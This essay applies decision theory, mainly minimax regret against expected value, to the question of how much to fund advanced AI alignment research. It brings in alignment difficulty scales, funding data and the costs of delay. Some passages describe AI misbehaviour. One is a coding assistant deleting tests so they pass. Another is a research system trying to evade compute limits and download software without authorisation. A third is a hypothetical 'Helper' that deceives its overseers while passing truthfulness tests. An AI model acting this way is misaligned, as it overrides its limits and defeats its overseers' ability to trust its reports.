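# Regret and the unknown difficulty of AI safety: what we would wish we had prioritised if basic measures suffice

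## The question and the scale of alignment difficulty

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, rather than goals of its own. Nobody knows how much of this work more capable systems will need, but people have to decide now how much money and time to commit to it. A foundation dividing this year's grant budget, or a researcher choosing a field for the next five years, will learn only later whether alignment needed far more effort or hardly any. Some will then wish they had chosen differently. In decision theory, regret is the difference between the value of the best available choice and the value of the choice made, given how the world turned out.

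Some researchers have already acted on their view of how hard alignment is. Early in 2026, the news site Transformer reported in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job in December 2025. He saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thinks current strategies will be enough. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer that a problem being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved, and that people have to keep doing the work.

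### What it would mean for basic measures to suffice

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing program pass its tests. An aligned assistant fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests, which gives the same passing result but leaves the program broken.

Basic measures are the safety techniques already in common use: training on human or AI feedback, standard testing before release, monitoring, access limits and ordinary security. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind that people prefer. In Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, an AI model does much of the judging, using written principles.

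Advanced alignment research is the work that people need only if basic measures fail. One example is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can notice errors that the judge would have missed alone. People want methods like this because rating a model's answers works only as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, although a grandmaster easily spots a novice's.

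Whether basic measures suffice depends first on which systems they are meant for. Garriga-Alonso's profile at the research training programme MATS describes the alignment of current models as "basically solved" and places the remaining alignment risk in future ones. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, explains why that matters in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When a person can read the record of what a model did and judge it directly, developers can find a fault, fix it and check the fix. They lose that check when a system is smarter than its overseers.

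Whether basic measures suffice depends on how capable a system they must work on. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) describes two standards. The strict one requires a technique to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. The looser one only requires it to work on systems powerful enough to reduce the overall danger, for instance by improving cyber defence or by doing alignment research quickly and safely. It leaves later problems to people who will have aligned AI systems to help them. The looser standard is much easier to meet, so two people who disagree about whether alignment is easy may only be using different standards. Even so, it requires measures to work on systems well beyond chatbots. Measures that work on today's products but fail on the first system able to do irreversible harm would not suffice in any sense that should reassure a funder.

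The claim is that the techniques work when applied carefully, but any particular company may not apply them carefully. The 2024 follow-up to Martin's post, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, compares the easy end of the scale to a high-stakes version of ordinary debugging, and gives an example where this debugging was not done. An AI system built to carry out research on its own tried to get round limits on its computing use and to download software libraries without authorisation. Its objective rewarded completing research and contained no constraint on resources. The system did not hide any of this, and ordinary feedback, properly applied, could have corrected it.

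Finally, only catastrophic failures caused by a system pursuing the wrong goals count against sufficiency. Occasional rude or mistaken answers do not, and neither does a criminal's use of an obedient system, which Martin expects to be a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is.

A funder has to choose without knowing which of two cases is true. In the easy case, basic measures prevent catastrophic misalignment if developers apply them diligently. In the hard case, even diligent use of these measures does not prevent it.

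### From three scenarios to ten levels

The idea of planning around an unknown level of difficulty took its present form in March 2023, when Anthropic divided the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, safety failures carry very little chance of catastrophe, because techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are "already largely sufficient for alignment". In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. These scenarios range widely, from easier ones where developers make good progress by refining Constitutional AI to harder ones where their best hope is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a network's reasoning from its internal workings. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, and the right course is not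 to build one.

Only the optimistic scenario is clearly the easy case. The intermediate and pessimistic scenarios both fall mostly under the hard case, but the best choices in them are quite different. Extra alignment research has its greatest effect in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, it cannot make the systems safe, and its main use is to produce evidence strong enough to persuade the world to stop development. So if basic measures fail, the right thing to have funded may be alignment research or efforts to halt development, depending on the scenario.

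Anthropic also pointed out that the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It advised continuing to assume that a pessimistic scenario might be true until sufficient evidence rules it out. When asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was, its researcher Chris Olah declined to give an official distribution. He estimated that his colleagues' views averaged out to something near "a uniform prior over possibilities", or about equal weight on each.

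Later in 2023 Olah drew the range as a line with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, impossible. (P versus NP is an open problem in mathematics, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) People still use this scale when they argue about the difficulty of alignment. Hubinger, for example, says that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, the world is at the trivial or steam-engine end. He thinks the Apollo range is still very possible.

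Readers have taken the marks in two ways, as amounts of total effort or as kinds of safety problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries the first reading with numbers, very rough ones that its author obtained largely from AI models:

| Undertaking | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
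| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

Apollo took a hundred times as much work as steam-engine safety, but P versus NP, which is further along Olah's line, has taken less work than either. Beyond Apollo, then, the line measures how little extra money and staff help with a problem, rather than how much work it takes. They help less because the solution depends on an idea that few people are equipped to have. This difference matters to someone dividing a budget.

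The author guesses that alignment is somewhere between steam engines and Apollo in difficulty, and rules out "trivial" because 25 years of work have not finished the job. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the years spent on a problem show how much effort people made, and if alignment is easy, much of that effort was unnecessary.

Martin took Olah's line and cut it more finely, asking at each step which technique would be enough to align a transformative system, meaning one capable of changing the world's whole strategic situation. In condensed form the ten levels are these:

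| Level | What is enough | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without plainly bad goals | (Systems follow the commonsense meaning of instructions) |
| 2 | RLHF, done diligently | Crude instructions miss edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback is too thin a signal |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: supervision with AI help that outdoes unaided people | Systems learn to satisfy human judges instead of the goal |
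| 5 | Oversight improved by AI research assistants | Existing oversight methods fall short |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the system's internal workings | Deception survives even perfect judgement of behaviour |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | Systems defeat oversight and inspection |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Failures come too fast, or only after release |
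| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Deep learning itself is the obstacle |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The order of the levels is Martin's own attempt, and he suspects there are big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. He draws the second of his two boundaries just before level 8, following Nate Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in ability that makes earlier alignment methods obsolete.

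The most important boundary for the easy case comes after level 3. Up to that point, a developer can rely on how a system behaves. If it does well across a wide enough range of situations, it is probably fine, and if it does badly, the developer sees the fault and corrects it. Past level 3, Martin follows the researcher Ajeya Cotra in assuming that a system which understands its situation and gets perfect scores from human raters has probably learned to predict the raters rather than adopted the goal they intended.

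*How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates this with an imaginary assistant called Helper, which is superhumanly good at forecasting and scores very well on tests of truthfulness. A user asks it whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit. The true answer is yes, but the overseer would rather hear no, and human experts cannot analyse the policy. Helper says no. It has told the truth on every question that people could check, because a lie would have lowered its score. An honest system would have produced the same test results, so more tests of the same kind could not have told the two apart.

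Martin's boundary rests on an assumption about how capable systems learn rather than on experiments, and someone who doubts Cotra's argument may expect levels 2 and 3 to extend a good deal further. The easy case could also reach slightly past level 3, because his levels rank ways of training and understanding a system, whereas basic measures include monitoring and access limits, which might contain a system that its training had failed to align.

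In 2023 Martin placed the alignment techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3. He thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, plausibly needed no more than that, but that a GPT-4.5 might need level 5. Those placements are now dated, but the required level can still rise as models improve, and safety depends on the techniques in use staying ahead of it.

According to the follow-up, the level of difficulty depends on the system's design, the tasks people need it to perform, and how complex the feedback must be before it performs them as intended. Constitutional AI alone might align a plain language model but fail on an equally capable system that learned by trial and error to maximise a score. Developers' choices can therefore make alignment easier or harder.

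### Three meanings of "by default"

People who expect the easy case often say that alignment will happen "by default". The phrase covers at least three different reasons for optimism.

The most sweeping claim is that intelligence itself brings good behaviour, because a sufficiently capable mind would recognise what is worth doing and do it. If so, even RLHF is optional. There is little evidence for this, and a machine that discovered some objective good might find that it doesn't include human survival.

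Another reason is that customers do not want a system that ignores instructions, so companies have to fix this fault to sell their systems. This argument is persuasive when the buyer sees the fault and suffers from it, but much less so for a rare or delayed catastrophe that would mostly harm people who are not customers.

In the most modest version, ordinary care is enough. Engineers test their systems, employees object to recklessness, and existing rules and norms apply as usual. Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, expects AI to go this way, with people testing systems and patching particular problems. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, argues from research on language models that "intent-alignment is basically happening", though he says he is not fully convinced.

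The easy case needs only the modest version, which makes it more likely than the other two but more fragile, because it stops holding once the care stops.

John Wentworth had given the phrase a narrower, technical sense in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He suggested that a network trained only to predict might form a simple internal concept of human values, much as image networks form a concept of a tree, and that later training on human feedback might lead the network to act on that concept. He gave about a 70% chance that the concept would form and, if it did, a 10 to 20% chance that the later training would have this effect. He put the overall chance of alignment by this path at roughly 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, since aligning one system does not guarantee that its successors stay aligned.

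### Measures that work and measures that someone uses

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a post from around the turn of 2026, describes two ways an easy alignment problem might still end in disaster, though one of them belongs with the hard case rather than the easy one.

In the first story, a careful developer aligns a system that is not quite dangerous and then scales it up. The old techniques fail on the new system in ways that minor adjustments would fix, but the tests miss the problem, so nobody gets the chance to make them. The author compares this to Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. One commenter objected that developers will train many smaller systems on the way to the large one, so a fatal surprise at the last step is possible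 but not likely. Whatever its probability, this story describes the hard case, because the developer applied the basic measures diligently and they did not prevent the catastrophe, even though the missing fix was small.

In the second story, the developer knows how to align the system but skips the work because it takes time and a competitor is close behind. This is the easy case, where basic measures would have been enough had the company used them. Further alignment research would have done little for that company. Pressure from regulators, customers or its own staff to use the methods it already had might have saved it.

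## How regret is calculated, with a worked example

A funder can make two opposite mistakes about alignment: paying for advanced research that nobody turns out to need, or leaving out research that turns out to be essential. Regret puts both on one scale, because the funder can work it out separately for each state of the world:

regret of an option in a state = value of the best available option in that state − value of the chosen option in that state

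The best option in a given state has zero regret in that state, and any worse option has positive regret. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, uses "regret" as shorthand for sub-optimality, the welfare a decision-maker loses by not knowing the true state.

In ordinary speech, regret is also a feeling, and in 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, built theories of choice around it. As Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe the idea in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, people feel a loss when they learn that another option would have been better, and may give up some expected money to avoid that feeling. For example, a foundation director who dreads blame for wasted grants might cut alignment funding. Such theories help predict what the director will do, but someone who wants to know what the grants would achieve should leave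 out the dread and count only the value lost.

### Three ways to spend a budget

Suppose a foundation has three options. Option A puts most of the money into advanced alignment research, B balances that research against other problems, and C puts most into other problems. The values in the table are invented. Each one shows how well things go overall if the foundation picks the corresponding option.

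| Option | Value, easy case | Value, hard case | Regret, easy case | Regret, hard case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mostly advanced alignment research | 80 | 50 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B: balanced | 88 | 42 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| C: mostly other problems | 92 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the easy case C would have been best, at 92, so a foundation that picked A has a regret of 12. In the hard case A would have been best, at 50, so a foundation that picked C has a regret of 30.

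Minimax regret is the rule of picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is B, which is never the best option but is always within 8 of the best. The result depends on the invented numbers. If A were worth 85 in the easy case instead of 80, its largest regret would be 7 and the rule would pick A. So a funder who wants to use the rule has to estimate how much value is lost by funding alignment research that turns out to be unneeded. The funder needs numerical values for the outcomes, not just a ranking, because regret is calculated by subtracting one value from another.

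The table also leaves out real funders' ability to learn and adjust after their first choice, and the possibility that what they fund affects which case is true.

Minimax regret goes back to Leonard Savage's paper *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Savage was responding to a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, now usually called maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic". In the table the worst outcomes are 50, 42 and 20, so maximin picks A. If A were instead worth 43 in both cases, maximin would still pick it over B, giving up 45 points in the easy case to gain one point in the hard case. A would then have a regret of 49 in the easy case, and minimax regret would pick B.

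The rules also treat hopeless situations differently. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained software agents to navigate mazes that another program generated. When they rewarded the generator for every failure by the agent, it produced mazes with unreachable exits. It produced difficult but solvable mazes when they rewarded it only for mazes in which a second agent did better than the first. An impossible maze causes no regret, because nobody could have done better in it.

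Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, where alignment research cannot succeed, is like the impossible maze. If A, B and C all end in the same disaster, the scenario has no effect on a minimax regret choice between them. Under maximin, even a slight difference between the options in that scenario could decide the choice. If stopping development is also an option, the scenario does count towards regret, because the foundation could have done better.

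Anderson and Zachary compared the pessimistic rule with minimax regret on random problems with two scenarios and three options, as in the foundation's problem. They drew every cost at random between 0 and 1 and treated the scenarios as equally likely. The average cost was 0.343 under the pessimistic rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, which is about 4% lower.

### Why regret adds nothing to a trusted probability

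If the foundation is willing to put a probability on the easy case, it can calculate each option's expected value, which is the average of its two values weighted by how likely each case is. Option A has the highest expected value if that probability is below 0.5, option B if it is between 0.5 and about 0.85, and option C if it is higher.

The foundation could average the regrets in the same way and look for the smallest average. Each cell gives the expected value followed by the expected regret.

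| Probability of the easy case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59.0 and 3.6 | 55.8 and 6.8 | 41.6 and 21.0 |
| 0.7 | 71.0 and 8.4 | 74.2 and 5.2 | 70.4 and 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 77.0 and 10.8 | 83.4 and 4.4 | 84.8 and 3.0 |

In every row, ranking the options from highest to lowest expected value gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest expected regret. This is true for any table and any probabilities, because the two numbers in each cell of a row always add up to the same total (62.6, 79.4 and 87.8 for the rows here). That total is what the foundation would get on average if it could always pick the best option for the true state, so it doesn't depend on what the foundation actually picks. If one option's expected value is a point higher than another's, its expected regret must therefore be a point lower.

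If the easy case has a probability of 0.9, A has an expected regret of 10.8 and C only 3, even though the worst regret from neglecting alignment is 30 and the worst from overfunding it is 12. Expected regret already weights the larger loss by its probability, so a foundation that trusts that probability shouldn't count the loss again as a reason to lean towards alignment. An irreversible loss might justify giving C a value far below 20 in the hard case, but that change belongs in the table, before averaging.

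Regret is also a poor test of whether someone chose well. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 for the easy case and the foundation picks A. If the easy case holds, the foundation has a regret of 12, even though A was the best choice given the evidence. Another foundation with the same evidence picks C and has no regret, but only by luck, because C's expected value was 17.4 points lower than A's.

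A critic who looks back at alignment spending and finds large regret has therefore shown that the money would have done more good elsewhere. To show that the funders chose wrongly, the critic must also show that they misjudged the evidence they had. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, makes a related point about economists who design studies to guide policy. A guarantee based on minimax regret applies to the method they use to reach recommendations, not to how a particular recommendation will turn out.

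### Choosing without a probability

Minimax regret can therefore add something only if the foundation has no probability for the easy case, or doesn't trust the one it has. Planners call this situation deep uncertainty. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, applies the term when nobody can assign a particular probability distribution across models, scenarios or parameter values. Alignment may be an example, since even Anthropic gave no official probabilities for its three scenarios.

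Several fields already use the rule for this reason. Anderson and Zachary describe how National Grid, which planned Britain's electricity network, used it, under the name Least Worst Regret, to decide each year which reinforcements to start. Such decisions can cost individual firms a lot of money, and a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's personal probabilities helps a public body avoid suspicion of favouritism. In 2017, Cai, Golub and Hertel used the rule to choose investments in agricultural research without assigning probabilities to how society and the economy would develop.

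*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines the rule with ordinary averaging. The researchers built 100 model structures from the published literature. They averaged over the uncertain numbers within each structure, but assigned no probabilities to the structures and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all of them. An alignment funder could similarly use probabilities for questions with a track record, such as how often a research grant produces a usable method, and minimax regret for the uncertainty over whether alignment is easy or hard.

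*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) rejects a simpler way to handle ignorance, treating every possibility as equally likely, because it is essentially arbitrary. The foundation's table helps to explain why. If the easy and hard cases are given a probability of one half each, A and B tie at 65. If Anthropic's three scenarios are given a third each, and only the optimistic one counts as easy, A is clearly better. Martin's ten levels, with the first three counted as easy, also favour A. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided, even though the foundation knows the same amount about alignment in all three calculations.

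A related weakness of minimax regret is that the answer depends on which scenarios are on the list. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner can vary a decision continuously along one dimension, at most two scenarios determine the result, under some conditions on the shape of the costs. Suppose the foundation can choose any mixture of A and B, with values that change in proportion. Its best choice is one quarter A and three quarters B, which has a regret of 6 in both the easy and the hard case. Adding twenty more levels of difficulty wouldn't change that choice as long as none of them gave the mixture a regret above 6, but adding one extreme scenario could change it completely. So a planner who uses minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on a few equally arbitrary scenarios.

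### How an option that nobody picks can change the choice

The standard objection to minimax regret is that its choice can depend on which other options are listed. To illustrate, we can add option D, a long halt to AI development. It is worth 40 in the easy case, because the world goes without the benefits of AI, and 60 in the hard case. These values are invented too.

| Option | Value, easy case | Value, hard case | Regret, easy case | Regret, hard case | Largest regret |
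|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 88 | 42 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 92 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| D: long halt | 40 | 60 | 52 | 0 | 52 |

The rule now picks A instead of B, even though the values of A and B are the same as before. The foundation doesn't choose the halt, which has the largest regret of all. The only change is that the best possible result in the hard case has risen from 50 to 60, which adds 10 to the hard-case regret of every option except the halt. This raises B's largest regret above 12, while A's largest regret, in the easy case, stays at 12.

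This violates a principle that decision theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an option should not change the choice among the existing ones. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954, and Manski quotes him as considering it "very serious". Maximising expected value satisfies the principle. With D on the list, a foundation that maximises expected value would choose the halt if the easy case had a probability below 0.2, but adding D would never change how it ranked A, B and C.

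B's win in the first table already depended on C, an option that the foundation rejected, because C raised the best available result in the easy case. Without C, the best result in that case is B's 88, so A has a regret of 8 there. B also has a regret of 8 in the hard case, so the two tie.

More troublingly, Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitably designed option to the list. In the foundation's case, this applies even to C, which had by far the largest regret. If we add option E, development at full speed with no safety work, worth 125 in the easy case and 0 in the hard case, the largest regrets become 45 for A, 37 for B, 33 for C and 50 for E. C now has the smallest, so it becomes the choice. If D and E are both on the list, the choice is B again.

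Someone who wants a particular result could exploit this. An advocate of more alignment research gains by getting a halt added to the list of options, even if nobody would vote for it, and an opponent gains by adding a reckless sprint. Anderson and Zachary raise the same concern about firms submitting competing projects to a planner, because a project the planner rejects can still determine which of the others goes ahead.

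Changing the formula does little to stop the choice from depending on which options are listed. Anderson and Zachary also show that, with at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. A funder who wants a choice that doesn't depend on the list therefore has to accept probabilities, explicitly or implicitly. Savage published the classic argument for probabilities in 1954, three years after his paper on regret. He set out conditions for rational choice and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if maximising expected utility.

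With three or more scenarios, comparing options in pairs can produce circular preferences. Anderson and Zachary give an example where a planner who considers only two options at a time prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. This can't happen with just an easy and a hard case, because comparing two options then only requires adding up each one's values and choosing the larger total. It could happen to a funder who separates the pessimistic scenario from the rest of the hard case.

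### How far the defence goes

Defenders of minimax regret reply that option D is relevant. If a halt would have been worth 60 in the hard case, then a foundation that chose B missed the best result by 18 points, not 8, and it makes sense to take that into account. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states a weaker principle that the rule does satisfy: a new option that doesn't beat the best existing one in any state cannot change the choice among the existing options. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this protects the rule against the decoy effect, in which adding a plainly inferior product makes a similar one look more attractive. In the foundation's table, a halt worth 50 or less in the hard case would change nothing, and A overtakes B only if the halt is worth more than 54.

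Manski argues that breaking a principle matters only if it makes people worse off. He notes that when minimax regret gives a single answer, that answer is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The foundation would therefore not give up value in one state without gaining some in another. But this doesn't show that A is a better choice than B, because neither dominates the other.

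The reply is strongest when the chooser could bring about the added option. A government that could join an international halt should include D in its table. A foundation with a modest grant budget cannot stop AI development, so D belongs in its table only as something it might campaign for, with its value reduced to account for the chance that the campaign fails. Much of the trouble with the list of options disappears if choosers include only what they can do.

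Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret picks an option that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such an option exists and that the gap between success and failure is larger than any difference among successes or among failures. If one research programme could prevent catastrophe in both the easy and the hard case, and its cost was small compared with the catastrophe, the rule would pick it. But the proof assumes that such a programme exists, and much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether any research could prevent catastrophe in the hardest scenarios.

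These calculations matter only if probabilities are unavailable. Sunstein calls a situation Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. He gives AI as an example, asking on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60% as the probability that it causes horrific harm within 50 years. Many economists deny that probabilities are ever unavailable. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices from which an observer could infer probabilities, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty.

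Sunstein's conclusion gives minimax regret only limited support. The rule he discusses is maximin, and he defends it mainly for situations where one option has a much worse worst case than the other and people would lose fairly little by avoiding that option. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he judged the rule a bad idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. His test resembles a regret calculation, since it depends on how much worse the worst case is and what people would lose by guarding against it. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give at least a probability range, such as between 1% and 5%.

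If the foundation has a probability range for the hard case, it should use it. Minimax regret on its own gives the hard case the same influence whether its probability is 40% or 1%. At 1%, choosing A over C lowers expected value by 11.6 points, yet the rule would choose A if a halt were added to the list of options. Defenders of the rule can answer that planners should include only plausible scenarios, but deciding what is plausible requires a rough judgement of probability.

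Manski describes a compromise in which the planner calculates each option's expected regret at every probability in the range and picks the option whose highest expected regret is lowest. Suppose the foundation is confident only that the probability of the easy case is between 0.6 and 0.9. The highest expected regret is then 10.8 for A, 5.6 for B and 12 for C, so it picks B. Adding the halt as an option raises these figures to 11.8, 9.6 and 16, and the halt's own figure is 46.8, so the foundation still picks B. Adding the halt can't change the choice to A this time, because B has a higher expected value than A at every probability above 0.5. To choose between A and B, the foundation only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.5.

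## What unneeded alignment work and delay would have cost

In the foundation's first table, spending most of the budget on advanced alignment research lost 12 points in the easy case, but that number was invented. A real estimate has to start with the people and money that went into research nobody needed. If worry about alignment also slowed AI down, everyone waited longer for whatever good it can do. The loss from that delay could be much larger than the loss from the research, but estimating it requires far shakier assumptions.

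### How many people and how much money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were about 300 and 100. One commenter thinks the count misses dozens of organisations, but the field is small even if the true number is several times higher. A commenter on the LessWrong version compares it with green jobs in the UK, which numbered 690,900 full-time equivalents in 2023.

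Technical safety staff grew by about 26% a year over those three years. A commenter on the same post estimated that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If that is right, technical safety staff have been a shrinking share of the people who work on AI.

Safety staff inside the companies are harder to count. In a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson roughly estimated that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share of publications had risen at OpenAI and fallen steadily at Anthropic. The author notes that the fall may only mean that Anthropic's product teams now publish more.

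Grants are easier to follow. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
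| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | $32 million | $138 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The $1 billion listed for Coefficient Giving is its whole allocation for catastrophic risks. The totals also leave out what companies and governments spend on their own safety work.

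Safety grants are tiny next to spending on AI as a whole. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Much of that pays for the data centres that AI runs on. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 was about 390 times the safety grants expected that year, down from about 720 times in 2025.

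### Which part of it would be wasted

If basic measures suffice, nobody should regret paying for them. Much of the grant money also funds work on dangers that remain when AI systems do what they are told. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation's programme covers model safety, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and the effects of AI on young people. Astralis funds international cooperation, and Macroscopic lists misuse and AI welfare among its interests.

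If basic measures suffice, the spending we would regret is on advanced alignment research, which the funding totals do not list separately. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding combined, and security counts as a basic measure. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute with backing from companies and philanthropists, has over £27 million, much of it presumably for advanced methods. The most speculative work gets far less. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 in its first round, to eight of more than 100 applicants.

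Advanced alignment research therefore probably receives less than half of the $1.85 billion, which would put the most that could be wasted at about $900 million a year.

Even this research would not be a complete loss. RLHF itself came out of work on alignment, and companies now use it to build ordinary chat assistants. A funder who paid only for existing safety techniques in 2017 would have turned down one of the measures that the easy case depends on. Other projects improve products whether or not they prevent a catastrophe. People would pay for a more honest assistant, for example, and Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave (2025) in which training against a lie detector cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

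A company that sells a coding assistant has to stop it from faking test results, because programmers notice. If a foundation pays for that work first, the company saves money and the world gets research it would have had anyway. Some companies also fund outside safety research. In October 2026 Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI runs on, committed computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Its customers will buy more chips if agents are trustworthy. So the grants most likely to be wasted if basic measures suffice are those for problems that no customer would notice, but these grants are also the most valuable if basic measures fail, because nobody else has a commercial reason to fund the work.

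### What the people and money would have done instead

Wasted resources matter only as much as the good they would have done in their best alternative use. For Coefficient Giving, one alternative is health programmes in poor countries, which it also funds. GiveWell, which recommends such programmes to donors, announced that Coefficient had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It said that cuts in foreign aid had made the need greater than a year earlier.

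If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, $900 million would save 180,000 lives. The real number would be lower, because $900 million is about five times what Coefficient set aside for GiveWell, and the cheapest opportunities would run out first. Still, 100,000 or more lives every year is a serious loss if the research does nothing.

Other funders' money would probably have gone elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund put 86% of its 2025 grants into AI and 7% into biosecurity. In 2026 the fund added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, but these were only $2–4 million each. If its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, had not had alignment to worry about, he might have funded work on other AI problems or given less. It would therefore be wrong to value every alignment dollar as if it would otherwise have gone to a malaria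 programme.

Researchers also have alternatives, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso acted on this reasoning when he left his AI safety job in December 2025. He gave up only the speculative part of the work. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he says people should still do "all the obvious things for alignment" and watch for signs of trouble, which means keeping the basic measures. Because he thinks alignment is less of a worry, he wants people to turn to other problems, and his list begins with factory farming and the welfare of digital minds. He deliberately leaves out health and poverty because he expects growth to solve them if people share power well after AI transforms the economy. If people don't, he thinks the sick and poor will lose out anyway.

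Someone who accepts that argument would not measure the waste in malaria deaths. But the argument is weak when applied to people who are ill now, because a child who dies of malaria in 2026 gets nothing from growth in the 2030s, however fairly people share it.

Garriga-Alonso also warns that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger, because their jobs and their sense of importance depend on it. If so, researchers will be slow to leave even after good evidence for the easy case appears, and the waste will last longer. But leaving is hard for someone who has spent years learning a narrow skill, so a researcher who leaves anyway is at least not protecting his job.

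One departure hardly changes a field with about 600 technical staff, and someone else may fill the place. FAR.AI, one of his former employers, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured that sum in commitments during 2025 and planned a large expansion. If the grant forecasts for 2026 are right, money for AI safety has more than tripled in a year, and training researchers takes longer than that. In that case skilled people are scarcer than money, and if basic measures suffice, most of the waste would be in careers.

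### How to count the cost of delay

Delay has a simple formula:

cost of delay = years lost × benefits per year

Aligned AI could bring higher incomes and better products, but the argument against delay is usually about deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If aligned AI would eventually prevent some of these deaths, each year of delay means roughly one more year of the deaths it could have prevented.

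| Delay | If AI would prevent nearly all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.4 million | 240,000 |
| One year | 62 million | 6.2 million |
| Two years | 124 million | 12.4 million |

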